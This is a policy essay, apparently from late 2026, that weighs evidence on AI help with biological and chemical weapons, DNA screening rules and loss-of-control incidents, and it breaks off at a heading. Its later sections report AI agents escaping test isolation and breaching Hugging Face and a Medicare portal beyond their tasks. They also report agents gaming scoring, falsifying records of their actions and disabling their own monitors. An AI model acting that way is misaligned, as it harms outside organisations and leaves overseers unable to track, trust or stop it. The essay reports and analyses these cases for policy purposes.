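Governments disagree about restricting AI models partly because they make different guesses about how much the models help people build chemical or biological weapons. The case for limiting who can use a chatbot is strong if it lets a beginner do what previously took a trained biologist, but if it mostly saves time on reading, the same limits burden researchers and allies while preventing few attacks. Most of the evidence is about biology, and the best of it comes from one laboratory trial of models that are now well over a year old.

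### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without instruction in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial did not test how well companies guard them.

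The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing all three tasks at the core of the process. Four of the participants with chatbots (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Specialists had expected a different result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

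The chatbots did help people make partial progress. In the cell-culture task, where participants had to keep living cells growing, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group succeeded. With more time, some of these people might have finished the tasks.

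The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which seems fair.

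Participants also had it easier than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of an experiment to ask what had gone wrong. Someone with more practice might have got more out of the same models.

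### High test scores and failed experiments

The same generation of models helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with chatbots also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

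The comparison with experts makes the beginners look somewhat better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no chatbot. Some of the beginners also had experience testing language models. But these weaknesses are not enough to explain the fourfold difference between beginners with chatbots and beginners without them.

The two studies are compatible because one tested written questions, which a model can answer, and the other tested laboratory work such as keeping cells alive, which takes manual practice and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, the people using chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

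Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the genetic assembly task. The chatbot group first requested materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Test questions don't reveal this problem because an expert has already worked out what to ask.

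A third reason is that help with an easy step makes little difference while a hard one still stops most people. In an invented example, someone must complete three tasks and has a 60% chance of completing the first, 20% for the second and 50% for the third. The chance of completing all three is 6%. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 75%, the overall chance rises only to 7.5%, or about one more success in a group of 77 people.

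This suggests that people with some training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and notice mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, makes this point about users with basic university biology. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a genetic assembly procedure 79 times as efficient, with trained scientists doing the bench work. Chatbots had misled the beginners on this kind of task. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from legitimate research, but it shows how much the results can depend on who is using the model.

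No public trial appears to measure how much AI helps trained people with this kind of laboratory work. METR considers such studies essential but much harder to organise, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. The lack of evidence matters for policy because a trained person who turns to crime has fewer obstacles to overcome.

### What the same numbers allow

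After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The range includes 1, which would mean that chatbots make no difference, and lower values, which would mean that they reduce the chance of success.

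To see what this means for policy, suppose that ten people or groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and that without AI each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. On average, one attempt would then succeed every hundred years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the effect of multiplying the chance of success by different values from the interval.

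| Effect of AI | Chance of success per attempt | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 0.074% | 135 years |
| × 1 (no effect) | 0.1% | 100 years |
| × 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.142% | 70 years |
| × 2.62 (top of the interval) | 0.262% | 38 years |

The trial is therefore consistent with no added danger and with a danger more than two and a half times as great. A minister could accurately say either that the research found no significant effect or that it could not rule out a doubling. The statistical model gives about an 85% probability that AI provided some help, meaning an effect above 1. The central estimate for completing the whole core sequence was slightly lower, at 1.32, and the interval again ran from no benefit to more than a doubling.

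The calculation makes a large assumption by treating success at a laboratory task as equivalent to success with a weapon. It also leaves out the number of attempts. If chatbots encouraged twice as many people to try, and each had the central estimate's chance of success, the average time between successes would fall to 35 years, which is worse than the top of the interval. A laboratory trial cannot measure that effect because the researchers recruit the participants.

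How much a doubling matters also depends on the risk without AI. If that risk were one successful attack in ten thousand years, doubling it might not justify cutting off millions of ordinary users. If it were one in fifty years, even the central estimate would be alarming. Two governments can therefore agree about the trial but disagree about restrictions if they have different estimates of how many people want to cause a pandemic.

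The models have also changed. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and two newer models arrived during its last weeks. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes in the tasks that stopped the beginners, so, as Hong and colleagues warn, the interval is a poor guide to the worst that current models could do.

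### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

AI companies have to make decisions before this kind of evidence exists. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Four leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable, and wants companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them. It accepts some delay in the evidence only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, a condition that open-weight models don't meet.

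Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, which could do much more damage, and groups with more expertise and resources. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

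Those two statements can both be true, because a model might save a capable group a lot of time without enabling it to create something new. But the distinction is a matter of judgement, and the company makes that judgement about its own product. In the system card for an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic had already reported a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although none of the plans appeared fully workable. The trial is evidence that the model helps experts, at least with planning.

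The lower threshold is precautionary. In May 2025, under an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave this kind of help to people with basic training. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own trials with beginners contributed to that decision. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial that later found no significant benefit. That trial could not rule out substantial help either, so it does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

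Other developers compare a new model with the models people can already get. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection describes a small trial it ran to judge how much risk releasing Beam would add. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. Kimi K3 users scored 6.6 on average, and Beam users scored 0.4.

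A company can reasonably ask how much its model would help an attacker beyond what existing models already offer. That question can mislead a government, because the baseline rises every time someone publishes a more capable model. Each developer could truthfully report that its product adds little, while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. A government also needs a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with only a search engine.

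Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and described ways to make them more consistent, including shared libraries of tasks. Companies can now choose their own task, comparison and passing mark, so two companies that both report little added risk may mean quite different things by it.

### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. A researcher might enter the shape of a protein and receive a list of sequences likely to produce that shape. Unlike a chatbot, which gives advice in ordinary language, the tool cannot explain how to run a laboratory. Until recently, its users also needed programming skills and enough biology to judge the results.

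A chatbot might make a known weapon accessible to more people, while a design tool might let a skilled group create an agent that is worse than any found in nature or that evades existing vaccines and tests. Fewer people are able to use a design tool, but the possible harm is greater. Rules based on training computation often do not cover these tools.

General-purpose agents are now combining the two. GovAI, a research institute, explains in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents can increasingly carry out parts of a design process themselves, whereas earlier chatbots could only tell the user what to do. It adds that experts can use agents to test many more designs than before.

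*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested how well general-purpose models operate protein design tools. On the hardest task that people also attempted, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.84, between the averages for people with minimal qualifications (0.72) and people experienced with such tools (0.94). On two other tasks, the models beat the people. An agent may therefore give an inexperienced user much of the technical skill that used to restrict these tools to specialists.

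A design is only a prediction, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone would have to make the sequence and test it to know whether it did anything. The beginners in the laboratory trial got stuck at this stage, and governments have a chance to intervene there in ways that have little to do with AI.

### Chemical weapons

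Official texts usually mention chemical and biological weapons together, but most of the research and new money goes to biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the few uplift studies with a separate group for chemistry. Its researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams", which play the attacker. They assigned participants to one of the four CBRN fields based on their knowledge, and compared an unreleased frontier model with the internet. Separating the fields matters because a model could be good at textbook chemistry but poor at practical biology, and an average would hide both.

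There does not seem to be a public laboratory trial for chemistry comparable to the one in Massachusetts. The best-known demonstration is from 2022, when researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their specialised drug-discovery model had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of them, so the experiment shows how quickly a computer can produce candidates but gives little evidence of how hard it is to make a weapon.

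History suggests that chemical and biological attacks are hard to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant when it tried both in the 1990s. Its biological attacks failed, and its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. A chatbot might have replaced some of the chemists' knowledge, but the cult would still have needed the plant.

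Chemical attackers also need large quantities, because a chemical harms only the people it reaches. A pathogen reproduces, so a tiny sample may be enough to start an epidemic. Officials therefore keep lists of chemical precursors, the ingredients from which someone could make a weapon, and watch how much people buy and where it goes. More than 40 countries coordinate their export licences through the Australia Group. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, so officials often cannot tell much about a buyer's purpose from the substance alone.

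A DNA order reveals more than a chemical order, because the seller receives the exact sequence before making anything and can compare it with those of known pathogens and toxins. The quantity hardly matters, so suppliers of synthetic DNA mainly check the sequence and the customer, while chemical suppliers have to ask whether the amount makes sense for the customer's business.

Officials rarely explain why they say less about chemical risks than biological ones, but two reasons seem plausible. A chemical attack stays local, while a pandemic could reach every country. Chemical controls are also older, and the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, unlike the biological one, so biology has more obvious gaps for new measures to fill. These reasons don't show that AI adds less to the chemical danger. The public evidence is too thin to tell, and a model that gives poor advice on viruses could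 still help a criminal chemist.

### The new American rules on synthetic DNA

Biologists have long been able to order DNA online. When an order matches a sequence linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, a responsible supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. These checks, known as synthesis screening, were voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American government guidance back to 2010. The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's ASPR told readers to wait for the new version.

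The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

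The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. The machine must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

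NIST will test suppliers and their software, whereas under the voluntary system suppliers could largely vouch for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verification real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not apply to private buyers. A supplier that sells to universities may find it simpler to screen every order, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for the checks. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening can take business from those who do it. He has a commercial interest in making his competitors screen, but the incentive he describes is real.

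Two bills would close this gap. Under the Senate's S. 3741, the commerce secretary would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill is H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in 2027. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening in June 2026. Their support may well be sincere, but the requirement would burden their companies little, since the duties would fall on DNA suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy also places its duties on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

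AI makes screening harder. A designed sequence may not closely resemble anything in a database of known dangers, and NIST has warned that current tools could miss some of these sequences. Providers will need software that can judge what a sequence does as well as what it looks like. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions to meet by 2030. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, and criminals should find it hard to tell which providers might let an order through. Monrad and colleagues work for Sentinel Bio, which also helped to fund the laboratory trial.

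### Screening in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain issued guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to screen orders and customers, but compliance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require such checks across the EU. If the member states and the European Parliament adopted it, the act would be broader than the American policy because it would also cover private buyers.

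China's nearest equivalent is in its Biosecurity Law. Organisations that buy equipment or biological agents on an official control list must register the purchase so that the authorities can trace it, and individuals may not buy or own these items. The ban on individual ownership is stricter than anything in the American policy. But a control list covers items that officials have already named, whereas a screening rule requires suppliers to examine each new sequence. China does not appear to have a published general requirement for such screening.

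National rules can affect other countries because DNA suppliers sell internationally. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American conditions for market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. A European supplier that wants to keep selling to American universities will need certification. Most countries would probably welcome this American influence over their safety, unlike American control over their access to AI models.

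### Where governments can intervene

An attack with a biological weapon would have to pass through several stages, and governments can try to stop it at each of them.

| Stage | Example | What it can stop or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Filters, or access only for vetted users | Dangerous advice, including on chemistry | Copies of open-weight models without safeguards |
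| The DNA order | The American policy of November 2026 | Purchases of dangerous sequences | Chemical weapons, and buyers outside the rules |
| The laboratory | Bans on funding, approval of risky research | Dangerous work in known institutions | People who work in secret |
| Detection and treatment | Disease monitoring, vaccines | The spread of an outbreak, whatever its cause | The first victims, and most chemical attacks |

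Controls on models apply earliest and most broadly, but they also affect many people with legitimate reasons to ask. The Congressional Research Service cites an Anthropic report from September 2026 about working scientists who had bypassed the company's biological safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The safeguards failed to keep them out and may have hindered ordinary research. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

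The United States tightened its rules on laboratory research in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the government will no longer fund research likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, unless the research passes an enhanced review. Officials used to work mainly from lists of pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent, including unlisted ones that AI might help to design. The ban does not cover research done purely on computers, except where it involves a country or organisation of concern, so scientists may still design agents that the government would not fund anyone to make.

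The last stage is detection and medicine, where Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab belongs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, says DNA screening is necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spent on vaccines and preparing hospitals.

How much AI adds to the danger matters much more for the first stage, restricting chatbots, than for the others. If chatbots add nothing, restricting them for this reason brings no benefit, but DNA screening still hinders trained biologists who never needed a chatbot. If chatbots more than double the danger, screening becomes even more valuable because more people will get as far as ordering DNA. A government that cannot tell which is true therefore has good reason to start with screening and disease monitoring, which do not burden ordinary AI users.

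That argument does not justify ignoring the models, because screening does nothing about chemical weapons and the American rules will not be fully in force until late 2027. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Countries without a frontier developer have a further reason to focus on the later stages, because they can act there without permission from Washington or Beijing. A middle power can supervise its own laboratories, stockpile vaccines and require its DNA suppliers to screen orders.

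## Whether loss of control is already a matter for governments

Governments have to use trials with harmless stand-in tasks to estimate the biological danger. For loss of control, they have had real incidents to examine since the summer of 2026, but they disagree about what those incidents mean.

### What would count as evidence

Under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, control is lost only when it is practically impossible to recover. Evidence of this would be a system that keeps going after its operators try to stop it, preferably in ordinary use with the normal safeguards on. No incident of 2026 meets that standard.

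For people who want governments to act now, it is enough that a system exceeds its authority and affects outsiders before its owner finds out. They argue that governments that wait for stricter proof will act only after a case that nobody can reverse. Aviation regulators investigate near misses for much the same reason.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they gained access on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging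 Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day.

OpenAI could have found out sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected system offline after another alert on 5 July and resumed testing two days later.

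Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they still joined it. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

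Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get test answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were not aiming to damage Hugging Face.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. Because there was so much text, the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit this concern affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

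### An Australian health portal and other cases

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an earlier intrusion that came to light later, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

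OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email the next afternoon. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The other companies' cases look more like accidents. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that Anthropic found three intrusions into other organisations, the earliest from April, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The tests should have been isolated from the internet. A Meta model hacked another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly gave the model internet access. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI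 companies, according to The Decoder.

Britain's AI Security Institute has looked for the same behaviour in simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the tendency can grow from one model to the next. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the rates are not estimates of what customers would see.

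### Faulty tests or systems beyond their authority

The milder reading is that companies carelessly ran dangerous tests that people could still stop. The Anthropic and Meta cases fit this reading well, since somebody had left a connection open. The July attack fits it partly. OpenAI was running an internal research model without its production safeguards, which it says would have detected the activity, and it contained the agents once it understood what was happening. No published account describes an agent that survived an attempt to shut it down.

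But a company can't stop what it doesn't know about. The attack on Hugging Face had wound down about a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, so the company did not end it. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once. They also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. If agents get better at falsifying records, their owners will take even longer to discover what they have done.

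The Medicare case is the hardest to explain as a badly configured hacking test, because the agent was assigned to research medical spending and nobody had asked it to attack anything. That explanation still has some support, since the agent's model lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

So far, developers have kept the ability to stop their systems, but they have repeatedly failed to notice in time that they needed to. These failures justify compulsory reporting and outside investigation, which would be useful even if no worse incident ever happened. They do not justify a halt to development, because the case for a halt depends on a forecast that later systems will be much harder to stop.

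### AI systems that help build AI

That forecast depends partly on how much AI research AI systems come to do themselves. If AI agents develop their successors, AI may improve faster than outside testers can keep up with, and fewer people will have read the code. Agents may also work on the tools meant to monitor them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents doing internal coding work in early October disabled or weakened such tools, and that OpenAI could not yet explain why.

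The laboratories report rapid automation of their own research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

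When agents write most of the code, research speeds up by less than coding does. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents do it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because people still have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and judge the results. For the acceleration to sustain itself, agents would have to take over most of that too, and each new generation of agents would have to save more time than the increasing difficulty of the research adds.

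There is no good sign yet of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The research group Epoch AI measured a fairly steady rise in the best models' general capability, about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. A feedback loop should eventually make that rise accelerate.

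Anthropic's Dario Amodei reads the trend differently, writing in September that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports his warning that without a slowdown, AI could within six to 12 months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The July attack makes coordination among hundreds of agents easy to believe, but the rest of the forecast goes far beyond any incident so far. Still, a government that waits for the capability index to start rising faster may have little time left to write rules.

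### The developers' pauses

The companies themselves thought the incidents serious enough to stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

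On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reports. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

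These decisions show that developers can still stop, and will sometimes give up revenue to do it. They are harder to rely on as a safeguard, because the companies choose when a pause begins, what it covers and when it ends. For example, OpenAI's coding agents were at work on 3 October, so the September pause either had ended by then or did not cover that kind of work, and a foreign government would struggle to find out which.

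### American investigations

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Altman declined to appear at Hawley's subcommittee hearing three weeks later. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley wanted to hold developers liable under the ordinary principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a non-profit legal group sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to bar its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

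The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It plans to demand documents and question executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to talking about agents as if they were people. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

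An advantage of Ferguson's approach is that no company can blame its software. But the agents in the July attack did things nobody had told them to do, so a case would probably have to rest on the developer's carelessness or misleading safety promises. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its powers over unfair and deceptive business practices are also better suited to judging past conduct than to deciding whether the next training run is safe.

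### Australia's inquiry and planned law

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company would support compulsory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He told the inquiry that new real-time monitoring had helped the company warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

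On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, but it has not published the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Legislation is due in 2027.

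The review also suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find when nobody at the company intended the intrusion. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to show that the company's model engaged in harmful conduct and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Australian Federal Police has not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare case, saying it received no formal report of a crime.

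Tougher penalties could make companies less willing to look for incidents or admit to them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes another of the recommendations, which is to explore legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Australia probably needs both protection for prompt reports and penalties for concealment, because its own agency missed the break-in for almost three months.

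### Responsibility for a foreign company's agent

Australia could not have prevented the Medicare breach by choosing its suppliers more carefully, because OpenAI had not released the model and Services Australia was not an OpenAI customer. National models and domestic data centres would not have prevented it either. Most AI sovereignty plans cover the technology a country uses, but a country can also be harmed by a test it knows nothing about, inside a company it does not supervise.

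The usual rules on when one state is legally responsible to another come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Commission didn't write them for AI agents, but they would probably apply roughly as follows.

| Who runs the agent | Is that country's government responsible? |
|---|---|
| A ministry or the armed forces | Probably, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, because states answer for officials who do so |
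| A company acting on the government's instructions | Probably, for what the agent does in carrying them out |
| A company acting on its own | Not for the intrusion itself, but perhaps for ignoring a danger the government knew about |

The Medicare case belongs in the last row. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks. Nothing suggests that the US government knew about the agent in June, but it would find it harder to plead ignorance after another such case, now that the companies have disclosed so many. Australia does not appear to have made a legal claim against the United States, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman instead.

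States have accepted stricter rules for other technology. A 1972 convention on space objects makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, even if a private company owns the object. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. A similar treaty for AI would give governments a financial reason to supervise their developers, but the United States would bear much of the cost and would probably refuse to join.

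An apology was enough between allies, but a rival could see a similar break-in as an attack. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is meant for such cases, but it can help only if the developer notices what its agent did and tells its own government.

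## Whether dangerous capability can be kept from others

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to keep dangerous capability from its adversaries, and for eighteen days in June it restricted two models for the same reason. No such control works forever, because other developers eventually learn to build similar models. A control protects people only if it delays others long enough for defenders to repair software, tighten checks on DNA orders or prepare medicines.

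Capability spreads by five main routes. A foreign developer can buy advanced chips and train its own model, or rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. It can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A thief can copy a model's weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them.

| Route | What limits it | Main gap |
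|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | US export licences and the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| Renting chips abroad | The US rule of November 2026 | Data centres that don't know who their customers really are |
| Distillation | Developers' checks on accounts, and a threat of US sanctions | Fake accounts |
| Stolen weights | Mostly developers' own security | A single theft is enough |
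| Open release | Very little, since China's proposed licences would be automatic | Nobody can recall a copy |

### The H200 licences

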